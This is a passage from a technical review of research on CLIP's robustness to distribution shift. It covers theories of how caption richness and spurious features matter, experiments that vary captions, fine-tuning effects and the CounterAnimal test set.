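For the classifier, Xue and colleagues prove that accuracy is at most

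$$50\% + \frac{2}{(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2 - 8}.$$

This comes to 55.4% in the example, which the paper rounds up to 60%. The classifier therefore misclassifies nearly every misleading image. It has 100% accuracy on the training distribution, as does the contrastive model when $m$ is large enough, so they differ only in effective robustness.

The example depends on a very strong spurious feature. With $\alpha = 6$ instead of 10, the contrastive model needs only 1,280 classes, but the bound on the classifier rises to 74%. The proof also assumes that the training data includes every combination of features equally often, although Xue and colleagues say that it extends to large random samples.

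### How much the captions have to mention

So far the captions have mentioned everything in the image. To study less detailed captions, Xue and colleagues return to the cow example and let the caption describe the variation in the animal with probability $\pi_{\text{core}}$. Otherwise the caption gives only the average for the class, as the word "cow" alone would. They treat the background the same way, with a second probability, $\pi_{\text{spu}}$.

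The weight on the animal then falls from $1 + \sigma^2$ to $1 + \pi_{\text{core}}\sigma^2$, since only a fraction $\pi_{\text{core}}$ of the captions vary with the animal. (The theorem in the main text has $\pi_{\text{core}}^2$ instead. The covariance in the paper's appendix has the first power, and a direct calculation agrees with the appendix. The two versions give the same result when $\pi_{\text{core}}$ is 0 or 1.) With $\sigma = 1$ and the other values as before, the accuracies are:

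| Training | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Accuracy on images that break the correlation (%) | Accuracy on the whole shifted test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions never describe the animal's variation | 97.7 | 50.0 | 73.9 |
| Half of the captions describe it | 95.2 | 63.1 | 79.1 |
| All captions describe it | 93.3 | 69.1 | 81.2 |
| Classifier | 99.4 | At most 33.3 | At most 66.7 |

Richer captions lower accuracy on familiar images and raise it on misleading ones. With the squared version, accuracy on misleading images in the middle row would be 57.9% instead of 63.1%.

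Describing the background in more detail makes no difference here, because it changes only the covariance between the background in images and the background in captions, and the prompts don't include the background. A caption like "a cow in a field of short, dry grass" should therefore not help, whereas "a brown cow lying down in a field" should.

In the setting with many classes, the caption always mentions the core feature of the image's own class and mentions each other feature with probability $\pi$. This changes $A$ to $1 + \pi(m-1)\beta^2$ and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. The result is a sharp threshold,

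$$\tilde\pi = \frac{1}{(m-1)\beta^2} \left( \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\,\alpha^2 - 1 \right).$$

Above the threshold, the model gets everything right, and below it, accuracy is at most 50%. The threshold is 0.60 when $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 1/3$ and $m$ = 3,000. If the captions give only the class, $\pi$ is zero and contrastive training has no advantage.

$\pi$ and $m$ matter only through the product $\pi(m-1)$, which is the average number of other pairs' core features that a caption mentions. In this example that number has to exceed 1,791, or 639 with $\alpha = 6$. More classes lower the threshold for $\pi$, to 0.18 when $m$ is 10,000, but captions still have to mention just as many features on average. By comparison, the median caption in ImageNet-Captions is 17 words long.

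Real captions fall far short of this, so the threshold can't be a prediction about real data. The direction of the effect may still carry over, with mentions of an object in the captions of other pictures weakening its link to whatever usually accompanies it. Real spurious features may also be weaker than those in the example.

### The part of the advantage that comes from the loss

Xue and colleagues write that captions that are only labels do not improve robustness. This holds in the setting with many classes but not quite in the one with cows, where training with captions that never describe how the cows vary still leads to 50% accuracy on misleading images, compared with at most 33% for the classifier.

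These captions contain no more useful information about the animal than its label does, so the gain must come from the loss. The classifier in the theory minimises cross-entropy, which pushes it to fit every training image, including the rare exceptions. The linear loss only measures how features and captions vary together on average. If the classifier used a loss of the same kind, each feature's weight would be its covariance with the label, which is 1 for the animal and almost 1 for the background. Label-like captions give the same weights, so the classifier would also get 50%.

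On misleading images, replacing the loss accounts for at least 17 points of the difference and richer captions for 19. Real CLIP uses a cross-entropy over the batch instead of the linear loss. This cross-entropy also concentrates on pairs the model has not yet matched correctly, so real CLIP might not gain the 17 points.

An appendix to the paper examines supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together images with the same label and pushes apart images with different labels. In the setting with cows, this method learns a single direction in which the animal and the background count almost equally. Xue and colleagues state that it classifies almost no misleading images correctly, but equal weights would again give 50% accuracy. They are still right that a contrastive loss doesn't protect a model from spurious features if the loss treats all images of a class as interchangeable.

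They also argue that image-only contrastive methods such as SimCLR learn features much like CLIP's, because these methods contrast individual images. But such a network needs a classifier trained on labels before it can classify anything, and that classifier can learn to rely on the spurious feature again. By the same argument, CLIP should lose robustness when users train a classifier on its features instead of using text prompts.

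### Tests on coloured digits and photographs

Xue and colleagues first tested the theory by training models to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the lower digits had backgrounds in one of three shades of blue, and 99.5% of the higher digits had backgrounds in a shade of red. In the test, the colours were random. Each "caption" was a list of 200 numbers, with one entry for the digit and another for the colour. Each of these two entries gave either the exact digit or shade, or only an average for the group.

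The results matched the theory. When the captions usually gave the exact digit, the contrastive model was more accurate under the shift than a classifier, but it became much less accurate as the captions became vaguer about the digit. Including the exact shade made little difference. The classifier had the highest accuracy in distribution. Unlike the theory, this experiment used a small convolutional network for the images and a loss close to CLIP's, so the effect doesn't depend on linear image encoders or the linear loss.

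However, a caption with the exact digit is in effect a finer label. The contrastive model learned which digit each image showed, while the classifier learned only which of two groups the digit belonged to. A classifier trained to name all ten digits, with its answers then sorted into the two groups, might have been just as robust. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that detailed supervision helps, but not that the loss has to be contrastive.

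The tests on photographs used two captioned datasets: MSCOCO, which has 80 classes of everyday objects, and about 297,000 images from Conceptual Captions in 316 ImageNet classes. To save computing power in their main comparison, Xue and colleagues froze the image and text encoders of an existing CLIP model and trained only small three-layer networks on top, with either CLIP's loss or cross-entropy. They varied the width of these small networks to get a range of accuracies for each method. They measured accuracy under shift as the average over ImageNet and five related datasets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

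Models trained with CLIP's loss had higher accuracy under shift than classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy. Their robustness fell when the captions gave only the class. On Conceptual Captions, they were more robust than the classifiers with each of four image encoders.

This is weak support for the theory. Both methods had about the same raw accuracy under shift, so CLIP's effective robustness came from being less accurate in distribution. A small lead like this can arise from errors that affect all images alike, as in the experiments of Kempf and colleagues. Xue and colleagues expect a larger advantage with more data but did not test this.

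The fixed encoders are the more serious problem. They came from a CLIP model that had already learned from captions, and their image and text vectors already matched. Training with captions continues in the same way, while training a classifier discards the text encoder and learns a new output layer from scratch. The experiment may therefore measure how well each method preserves the robustness CLIP already had, and it is weak evidence about which method would produce robustness from the start.

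Xue and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by training complete CLIP models from scratch on MSCOCO, using between a quarter and all of the data. They then repeated this with a loss that no longer contrasted an image with the captions of other images in its class. The changed loss made the models less robust at a given in-distribution accuracy, as the theory predicts, although it had made no visible difference with the small networks on fixed encoders. The experiment included no supervised classifier, so it supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism makes CLIP more robust than supervised classifiers.

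### When the spurious feature is stronger

In the setting with cows, the animal and the background have the same average strength. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the same linear encoders and loss but make the background stronger, as it might be when it fills most of the picture. They prove that the contrastive model then fails on images that break the correlation, even though the captions fully describe every feature.

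Xue and colleagues' formula shows why. If the background feature is 2 for grass and −2 for sand, its covariance with the animal also doubles. The score becomes $2 z_{\text{core}} + 2 z_{\text{spu}}$, which is $2\zeta - 2$ for a cow on sand. This is positive only 16% of the time, down from 69%. Under Wang and colleagues' theorem with $\sigma = 1$, the model is wrong on at least half of these images once the background is 1.5 times as strong as the animal.

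Whether rich captions are enough therefore depends on how strong and varied the core feature is compared with the spurious one. Nobody has measured these quantities for real images, and it isn't obvious how to measure them.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with nine classes of object on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images in each class had the same background colour, and in the test set the classes appeared on other colours. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models on these images with CLIP's loss, using captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the background colour. Neither kind of caption made the models noticeably more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did.

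This result is consistent with the calculation for cows, in which describing the background has no effect. Neither kind of caption described how the objects varied, which is the detail that should matter. The result also shows that adding words to a caption doesn't guarantee robustness, and that CLIP's loss alone does little to make a model robust.

### When leaving something out might help

A later theory suggests that captions should leave some details out. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) allow nonlinear encoders and any dependence between features. In their model, a caption can omit a feature of the image or sometimes get it wrong, such as by describing a black cat as red. They prove that encoders that minimise an idealised contrastive loss represent only the features that captions always include and describe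 correctly.

Rich and accurate captions suit a model with many uses. But if a feature changes between training and test, captions that leave it out could make the model more robust. Cai and colleagues simulated data with ten features, two of which shifted in the test. Captions that mentioned more features made the learned vectors better for prediction on data like the training data, but leaving out suitable features improved classification under the shift.

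According to Cai and colleagues, a model whose captions never mention grass will not represent grass separately. In the linear theory, however, grass gets a weight whenever it correlates with the word "cow", even if no caption mentions grass. The theories differ because the linear loss rewards any feature that correlates with the caption, whereas Cai and colleagues' encoders are flexible enough to extract exactly what the caption states. If the animal alone determines the caption, grass gives these encoders no additional information.

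Real CLIP is probably somewhere in between. Its encoders are flexible, but with limited data and training it may still rely on the easy clue. Cai and colleagues also note that a feature missing from the captions can still be predicted from correlated features that are present, as is usual with spurious features.

They also measured how often captions in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images, mention 146 visual concepts. On average, a given colour appears in 2.16% of captions and a given object in 1.63%, but a given kind of photo editing in only 0.01%. These figures don't account for how often the images contain each concept. Still, they suggest that web captions mention some properties far more often than others, so a single measure of caption richness may be too crude.

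### Visual domains and the theory

Kempf and colleagues varied the number of visual domains, but Xue and colleagues' two settings don't include that variable. Both settings concern features that accompany a class in training but mislead the model in the test. A sketch may instead be difficult because it lacks the fur, colour and shading that identify a dog in photographs.

In the theory, captions have no advantage when a spurious feature is absent. If the background feature in the cow example is zero, only the animal affects the score, and every model that gives the animal a positive weight, including the classifier, reaches the same 84%. The theory therefore applies to sketches only to the extent that they contain misleading features, for instance if a white background or black outlines resemble something that appeared with another class in the training photographs.

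For misleading features, one way to represent greater diversity is a weaker correlation in the training data. If paintings and clipart show cows in more settings, $p$ falls. Suppose that it falls from nearly 1 to 0.75. The formula for the cow example, which Xue and colleagues do not apply to this question, then gives:

| Captions | Accuracy on misleading images, $p$ near 1 (%) | Accuracy on misleading images, $p$ = 0.75 (%) | Gain (points) |
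|---|---|---|---|
| Only the class | 50.0 | 69.1 | 19.1 |
| Full description of the animal | 69.1 | 77.3 | 8.2 |

Both models improve, and the one that learns only the class improves more because it relied more on the spurious feature at first. Kempf and colleagues similarly found that diversity raised the classifier's accuracy more than CLIP's. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the example has little in common with a ResNet-50 trained on 345 kinds of object.

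The partly-seen-domain setup matches the theory more closely. There, the sketch style becomes a spurious feature, because a model can use it to rule out every class that never appears as a sketch in the training data. Removing this bias helped CLIP and the classifier about equally, so CLIP was no better at resisting it. This result is consistent with the theory, because the sketch captions were all templates that gave little more than the class. Repeating the experiment with detailed sketch captions would test the theory, which predicts that the bias would then harm CLIP less than it harms the classifier.

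## What happens when the captions are changed

Xue and colleagues' theory predicts that captions make a model more robust when they describe how objects of the same class differ. Testing this requires training models on the same images with different captions, then comparing their accuracy under distribution shift. Researchers have varied captions in several ways, but often without measuring effective robustness. More informative captions usually make CLIP more accurate, but there is much less evidence that they make it more robust to unfamiliar images.

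### Template captions against Flickr text

Fang and colleagues trained CLIP on the photographs in ImageNet-Captions and found that replacing the Flickr text with template captions raised its ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5% but did not make it more robust.

Their figures also allow a rough calculation of effective robustness. The table uses a line through the classifiers that they trained on 30% and 100% of the same photographs, which fits their intermediate classifiers to within a point:

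| Test set | Template captions (%) | Flickr text (%) | Effective robustness, templates (points) | Effective robustness, Flickr text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 39.6 | 24.0 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 17.4 | 10.9 | −5.4 | −0.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 7.5 | 2.7 | −4.3 | −1.4 |
| ObjectNet | 13.9 | 9.1 | −3.2 | +2.3 |

By this measure the Flickr text looks better than the templates on all four tests, but this may not be evidence for natural captions, because the difference could come from mistakes that affect all images alike. The Flickr model gets 38% fewer ImageNet images right than the template model. If the template model lost 38% of its correct answers on every test, it would score 24.7% on ImageNetV2, 10.9% on ImageNet-R, 4.7% on sketches and 8.7% on ObjectNet. The Flickr model's actual scores are about the same on three of the tests and worse on sketches. A text encoder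 that had learned the class names badly could produce this pattern without any change in the image features.

Adding more Flickr text had a similar effect on accuracy and no visible effect on robustness. With titles alone, CLIP reached 26.2% on ImageNet and 9.5% on ImageNet-R (renditions). With titles, tags and descriptions on 80% of the photographs, it reached 27.1% and 9.0%.

Fang and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of caption. Putting a template in front of the Flickr text raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 0.4. CLIP trained on all of ImageNet with templates reached 76.6%, and adding the Flickr text where it was available changed accuracy by less than a point, whichever way they added it.

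### When captions beat images alone

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) found a larger role for captions in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, which compared CLIP with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses only images. They gave both methods the same ResNet-50 image network, images and random alterations, and tuned the settings of each. The main remaining difference was whether the network had to match an image to its caption or to another version of the same image.

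They measured transfer, which is how useful a network's features are for new tasks. For each of 12 other datasets, including birds, cars, food and textures, they kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features. These are the results after training on MSCOCO, which has about 120,000 images with five human-written captions each:

| Training | Accuracy on MSCOCO (%) | Average transfer accuracy (%) |
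|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 90.6 | 47.2 |
| SimCLR | 89.0 | 56.0 |
| CLIP, one caption per image | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, a random one of five captions each time | 89.8 | 61.3 |

CLIP transferred about 10 points better than the supervised classifier despite being less accurate on MSCOCO itself, which resembles a lead in effective robustness. SimCLR, which uses no captions, transferred almost as well. Most of the classifier's deficit therefore seems to come from learning only MSCOCO's object labels, and captions added 1.5 to 5.3 points over SimCLR.

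Training with captions improved transfer only when the dataset was large enough. With fewer than about 50,000 images from MSCOCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from YFCC, CLIP transferred worse than SimCLR. Above those sizes, CLIP transferred better, and SimCLR did not match it even when trained on more images.

### Descriptive captions and consistent wording

The thresholds differ because the three datasets have different kinds of captions. MSCOCO's annotators were told to describe the important parts of the image in at least eight words and to leave out proper names. Conceptual Captions contains filtered web text, and YFCC contains whatever Flickr users wrote. Santurkar and colleagues used BLIP, a model that matches images with text and writes captions, to score how well each dataset's captions described its images. MSCOCO scored highest and YFCC lowest. One MSCOCO image-caption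 pair contributed about as much to transfer as two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

MSCOCO also has different images, so they used BLIP to write new captions for 100,000 images from each of the other datasets:

| Training on 100,000 images | Conceptual Captions, transfer (%) | YFCC, transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no captions | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| CLIP, original captions | 53.1 | 34.7 |
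| CLIP, one BLIP caption per image | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| CLIP, five BLIP captions per image | 57.8 | 58.8 |

Replacing the Flickr text with BLIP captions raised transfer by 20 points on the same YFCC images. For Conceptual Captions, the new captions made little difference until there were several per image, presumably because the original text was already fairly descriptive. However, BLIP had learned from other captioned images, so its captions also brought in knowledge from outside the 100,000 images.

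Extra captions probably help partly by reducing the effect of variable wording. If one caption calls an object a "car" and the next calls it a "sedan", a model with little data has to learn both words separately. To isolate this effect, Santurkar and colleagues made artificial captions from MSCOCO's object labels. Captions that named every object, always using the same word for each type of object, gave 59.2% transfer accuracy. Naming only some of the objects lowered this to 57.7%, and switching between synonyms as well lowered it further to 56.6%.

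The first figure is higher than the 57.5% from single human captions, so a network can learn more from a plain list of objects than from a well-written sentence. But with five captions per image, human captions did better, giving 61.3% against 59.3% for artificial ones that consistently named a random part of the scene. People's descriptions evidently contain useful information beyond the object labels, but CLIP needs several descriptions of each image to benefit from it.

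Changes that took less effort also improved transfer. With a training set of 500,000 images, keeping only YFCC captions that looked like MSCOCO captions raised transfer from 58.8% to 60.4%, and BLIP captions raised it to 61.8%. On MSCOCO, paraphrases written by a language model raised transfer from 57.5% to 58.9%.

### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures, transfer accuracy and effective robustness. A linear classifier trained on labelled photographs of flowers learns what flowers look like from those photographs, so transfer accuracy does not test whether a model can recognise a flower in a style it has never seen. Transfer accuracy is also not adjusted for in-distribution accuracy. Better captions could therefore raise accuracy everywhere and leave effective robustness unchanged, as a larger training set usually does.

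The captions in the two studies also differ more than their lengths suggest. A typical caption in ImageNet-Captions is about twice as long as MSCOCO's minimum, but many of its words don't describe the picture. One photograph of a rocking chair has the title "Silent Rocker" and a description that starts with someone's mother leaving the building. A payphone photograph has a description of about 180 words. Text encoders like those that Kempf and colleagues trained take at most 77 tokens, so CLIP may not process the end of such a caption.

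Santurkar and colleagues suggest this happens because people rarely describe what is already visible in a photograph they post. Flickr text also varies widely in style and wording, which should hurt most on a dataset of under half a million images.

Both kinds of caption that Fang and colleagues compared leave out most of what the theory requires, so their result can't rule out that captions written to describe the image would help.

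The next step is to write detailed captions for the ImageNet-Captions photographs, train CLIP on them from scratch, and compare it with the template model and classifiers at equal ImageNet accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues did the captioning and training on YFCC but measured only transfer. If the 20-point improvement came with higher accuracy on sketches than the trend predicts, that would be much stronger evidence for the role of caption richness than any now available.

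### Caption detail and rare classes

Kempf and colleagues cite *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* by Wen, Zhao and colleagues as evidence that caption richness improves robustness. That study finds a benefit from more descriptive captions, but for a different kind of robustness, in which a model's accuracy on a class depends little on how common the class was in training. Class frequency varies widely in web datasets, which contain huge numbers of T-shirts and very few Kuvasz dogs.

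The measure is a rank correlation between each class's frequency in the training data and the model's accuracy on that class. A correlation near 1 means the model does well mainly on common classes. Wen and colleagues also correlated frequency with how often the model predicted each class, which shows whether it favours common classes. They tested on ImageNet, where all classes are equally common.

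CLIP was trained on ImageNet-Captions with either template captions or increasing amounts of the Flickr text. Captions were treated as more descriptive if they included more of the title, description and tags. Models trained on fuller text were more accurate, and their accuracy depended less on class frequency. With the least descriptive text, accuracy depended on class frequency about as much as it did with templates. However, many titles leave out the class name, so adding text also changes how often the caption names the object. Some of the benefit may therefore come from naming the class more often instead of from richer description.

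Even CLIP trained on template captions favoured common classes less than a supervised classifier did. Wen and colleagues had used the same image alterations and a similar final layer for both, so they looked for a cause in the training task. A classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes, while CLIP compares it only with those in its batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 classes, which vary from batch to batch.

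To test whether this matters, the researchers trained classifiers that considered only a random selection of classes at each step, always including the correct classes for the images in the batch. With this change, the classifiers' predictions depended on class frequency about as little as those of template-trained CLIP. Using around 100 classes worked best on this dataset, and moderate reductions in the number of classes also improved accuracy.

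A rare class is the wrong answer for almost every training image, so training an ordinary classifier repeatedly lowers that class's score. If the class is usually missing from the list of candidates, training lowers its score less often, and this part of CLIP's advantage does not depend on language.

Wen and colleagues also found that, with equal numbers of LAION images, more varied images within each class reduced the dependence on frequency, while the extreme imbalance of web data increased it. Replacing ImageNet's photographs with web images of the same classes, in the same proportions, lowered accuracy and reduced the dependence on frequency only when CLIP used a text encoder already trained on a much larger dataset. These experiments changed the distribution of the training images but still tested on ImageNet, so they do not measure accuracy under distribution shift.

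### How much of CLIP's benefit a classifier can copy

Wen and colleagues then tested extreme imbalance by cutting some ImageNet-Captions classes to one image or none. CLIP trained from scratch failed on those classes, so a contrastive loss and natural captions were not enough with so little data. CLIP did much better with a frozen text encoder from OpenAI's model, which had already learned how those classes relate to the others.

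A supervised classifier could also use the knowledge in OpenAI's text encoder. Wen and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with the encoder's vectors for the class names, but this helped with only a few of the missing classes. When they also trained the classifier on random selections of classes, it performed about as well on the missing classes as CLIP did with the frozen text encoder. The classifier's own training used only labels, but it still depended on a text encoder that had learned from 400 million captions.

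The same idea improved image-only training. DINO compares images with a large set of learned reference vectors. When DINO was trained on web images of ImageNet classes, using a random quarter of these vectors at each step raised average transfer from 56.7% to 60.0%, compared with 60.8% for ordinary DINO trained on ImageNet. Giving DINO a quarter as many vectors throughout raised transfer only to 57.1%, so most of the benefit came from choosing a new random subset at each step.

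With more data, CLIP can do surprisingly well on rare classes. Wen and colleagues counted 29 ImageNet classes that appear in fewer than 10 captions in YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained on that dataset recognised at least half of the test images for 12 of these classes, and every test image for one class that appeared three times. Some images may show a class that their captions do not name, so the true counts could be higher.

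A model could handle rare classes as well as common ones and still fail to recognise familiar classes in a new style, such as sketches. None of the controlled experiments in the study includes a test on drawings, so they cannot show that descriptive captions caused CLIP's lead on sketches or clipart.

Class frequency could still affect Kempf and colleagues' comparison. Merging ImageNet's dog breeds into one class must have made "dog" far more common than most other labels. A classifier that favours common classes might predict "dog" for unfamiliar drawings it can't classify reliably. Dogs are not among the test classes, so these predictions would always be wrong. Training the classifier on random selections of classes would be an easy way to check whether this contributes to CLIP's lead, and would require no new captions.

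### Rewritten captions and captions about different aspects

Synthetic captions have since become a routine part of training. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) reports that captions from an image-captioning model improve ImageNet accuracy and average performance on other benchmarks. Its predecessor, MobileCLIP, used five synthetic captions per image, but most of the improvement came from the first one or two. These improvements are weak evidence about effective robustness because the models were not compared at equal in-distribution accuracy.

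*MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) fine-tunes models with captions that combine a template naming the class with a generated description. It finds better generalisation under distribution shift on CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, which contain images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and on CIFAR10.1, a new collection of photographs in the style of CIFAR-10. Removing the template lowered performance slightly, while using templates instead of generated captions at test time lowered it considerably. Both the class name and the description seem to help, but none of these tests includes a new artistic style.

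Another approach keeps the original captions and changes how the model uses them. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AspectCLIP*, start from the fact that a web caption usually covers only one aspect of an image. Two pictures of aeroplanes may look similar, but one caption describes the aircraft's new paintwork and the other says only that the picture is digital art. An earlier method, CyCLIP, adds a penalty when two images are more or less similar than their captions are:

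$$\left(u_i \cdot u_j - v_i \cdot v_j\right)^2.$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the vectors of two images, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors of their captions. The penalty would push the two aeroplane images apart because their captions have little in common. AspectCLIP first sorts all captions into four groups by meaning. One group turned out to be mainly captions for artistic illustrations. The method applies the full penalty only within a group, and compares an image with other groups only through their average vectors.

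Yao and colleagues trained each method from scratch on the 3 million images of Conceptual Captions. The table gives the share of test images for which the correct class was among the model's five best guesses:

| Method | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.1 | 35.5 | 23.2 |
| CyCLIP | 41.4 | 40.7 | 26.5 |
| AspectCLIP | 41.7 | 45.4 | 27.0 |

AspectCLIP's large gain over CyCLIP was on ImageNetV2, which contains photographs. On sketches it gained only half a point, about as much as on ImageNet. Most of its improvement over ordinary CLIP on sketches came from CyCLIP's penalty, which does not take aspects into account.

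The ImageNetV2 result also needs confirmation, because AspectCLIP scored almost 4 points higher there than on ImageNet, and models normally lose accuracy on ImageNetV2. The experiment shows that CLIP can make better use of partial captions. It doesn't show whether richer captions would make CLIP more robust, because every method used the same captions.

### Captions and visual domains together

None of these studies varies caption richness and domain diversity together. Wen and colleagues come closest, since they changed both the captions and the variety of images within each class, but in separate experiments on different datasets and without controlling visual style. Santurkar and colleagues used BLIP to caption two collections with different images, but they did not sort the images by style.

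Kempf and colleagues controlled the styles but changed the captions only in their doodle experiment, where they removed the words that named the style. This did not change how fully the captions described the objects, which they still identified only by class name. The link between rich captions and CLIP's lead on diverse domains is therefore inferred from theory and from experiments that measured other things.

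Testing how captions affect CLIP's effective robustness would take at least four CLIP models, one for each combination of images (photographs alone or several styles) and captions (template or detailed). Classifiers trained on the same two sets of images would be the baseline. If detailed captions cause CLIP's lead over the classifiers, the lead should shrink when all the captions are templates. If training on several styles makes detailed captions more useful, they should add more effective robustness to the models trained on several styles than to those trained on photographs alone.

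The drawings would need detailed captions as well as the photographs, and DomainNet's templates do not provide them. A captioning model could write them, but such models have usually been trained on web images in many styles. If the captioner's training data included sketches of penguins, its captions could pass some information about those sketches to a CLIP model that is supposed to be trained without any. Having people write captions for a few thousand drawings in each style would avoid this problem, or at least help measure its effect.

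## Where CLIP's advantage shrinks or reverses

CLIP's lead in effective robustness over supervised classifiers is largest on drawings and paintings. On some other kinds of distribution shift, CLIP does no better than supervised classifiers, or does worse. The lead also depends on classifying images with text prompts, and it shrinks when CLIP is trained further on ImageNet.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

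Two common ways to adapt CLIP to a labelled dataset are a linear probe, which trains one new layer on features from the fixed image network, and full fine-tuning, which changes the whole network. Radford and colleagues (2021) found that adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there but lowered its effective robustness relative to the zero-shot model. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) plotted the best CLIP model of each kind on ImageNetV2. The zero-shot model was well above the baseline trend, while the linear probe had no effective robustness.

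They also measured other networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. Most were Big Transfer (BiT) models, some of which had been pretrained to classify Google's JFT images. As these models trained on ImageNet, their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose to a peak and then declined to zero, even though their accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 was still rising. Networks trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness.

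In the earlier invented example, fine-tuning that turned model A into model B would raise accuracy on both tests but lower effective robustness from 10.7 points to 0.3. Fine-tuning sometimes lowers accuracy under shift too, as Feuer and colleagues found for a large CLIP model.

The loss of effective robustness also depends on the test set. The BiT model that ended with none on ImageNetV2 still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

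Keeping the image network fixed doesn't prevent the loss. Andreassen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained only the last layer. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods and finds that out-of-distribution robustness is lowest for linear probes (61%) and highest for full fine-tuning (73%).

### Whether labels are to blame

Andreassen and colleagues also tested a BiT model that had learned from JFT's labels and never trained on ImageNet. They matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's and used the model without further training. It was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best zero-shot CLIP model but had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The results above therefore may not mean that learning from labels destroys robustness that came from captions.

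A model can therefore match CLIP on this measure without captions. Fang and colleagues also found that CLIP had no advantage over classifiers when it was trained on ImageNet photographs with their captions. Whether a model trains on ImageNet seems to matter more than whether it learns from labels or captions.

However, the BiT comparison measured robustness only on ImageNetV2, so it did not test drawings. It also used ImageNet as the only reference test, which favours models trained on other data. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes this advantage, so some of the robustness that seemed to be lost may never have existed.

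More varied pretraining helped. Peak effective robustness rose with the size of the random JFT sample used for pretraining, up to a point, and was higher for JFT than for ImageNet. JFT and ImageNet differ in both size and variety, so comparing them can't separate the two effects, and neither comparison varies visual style alone.

### Averaging the weights

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the robustness of a partly fine-tuned model while raising its ImageNet accuracy, and none worked at high accuracy. WiSE-FT is a later method that combines the original CLIP model with its fine-tuned version. If $w_0$ is the original value of a weight and $w_1$ its value after fine-tuning, the combined model uses

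$$w = (1 - \alpha)\,w_0 + \alpha\,w_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At 0 this is the original model, at 1 it is the fine-tuned one, and at 0.5 every weight is halfway between. The two models have the same design and one started from the other, which makes it plausible that the average still works as a network.

WiSE-FT models based on LAION had learned from ImageNet's labels, yet they kept some effective robustness even in Shi and colleagues' comparison with two reference tests. Exposure to those labels therefore does not have to remove the advantage. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, also rate WiSE-FT among the better-balanced fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning makes a model's confidence scores less reliable, but a simple rescaling corrects this for WiSE-FT.

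### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang and colleagues, whose theory predicts that CLIP fails when the background is a strong enough clue, also built a test set of animal photos called CounterAnimal. They collected 300 to 800 recent photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations. They then removed unclear photos and labelled the backgrounds by hand, using categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.

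They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on all the photos. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photos with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones.

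All the CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the hard photos, and supervised ImageNet classifiers generally lost less. The table compares models with similar accuracy on the easy photos, except for the first row, which is the model that chose the photos:

| Model | Trained on | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
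| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's data | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| Supervised VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

At equal accuracy on the easy photos, the CLIP models either match the supervised classifiers or trail them by up to about 5 points. The smaller of the two OpenAI models in the table matches VGG-11, a much older kind of network.

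Selecting photos by CLIP's own errors biases this comparison against CLIP. The bias is largest for the model used to select them, because some of its errors on the hard photos were due to chance, and the selection overrepresents those errors. CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 network but other training data dropped by only 22 to 24 points. Their errors weren't used to select the photos, but they probably share some of the first model's weaknesses, since they were also trained on web captions.

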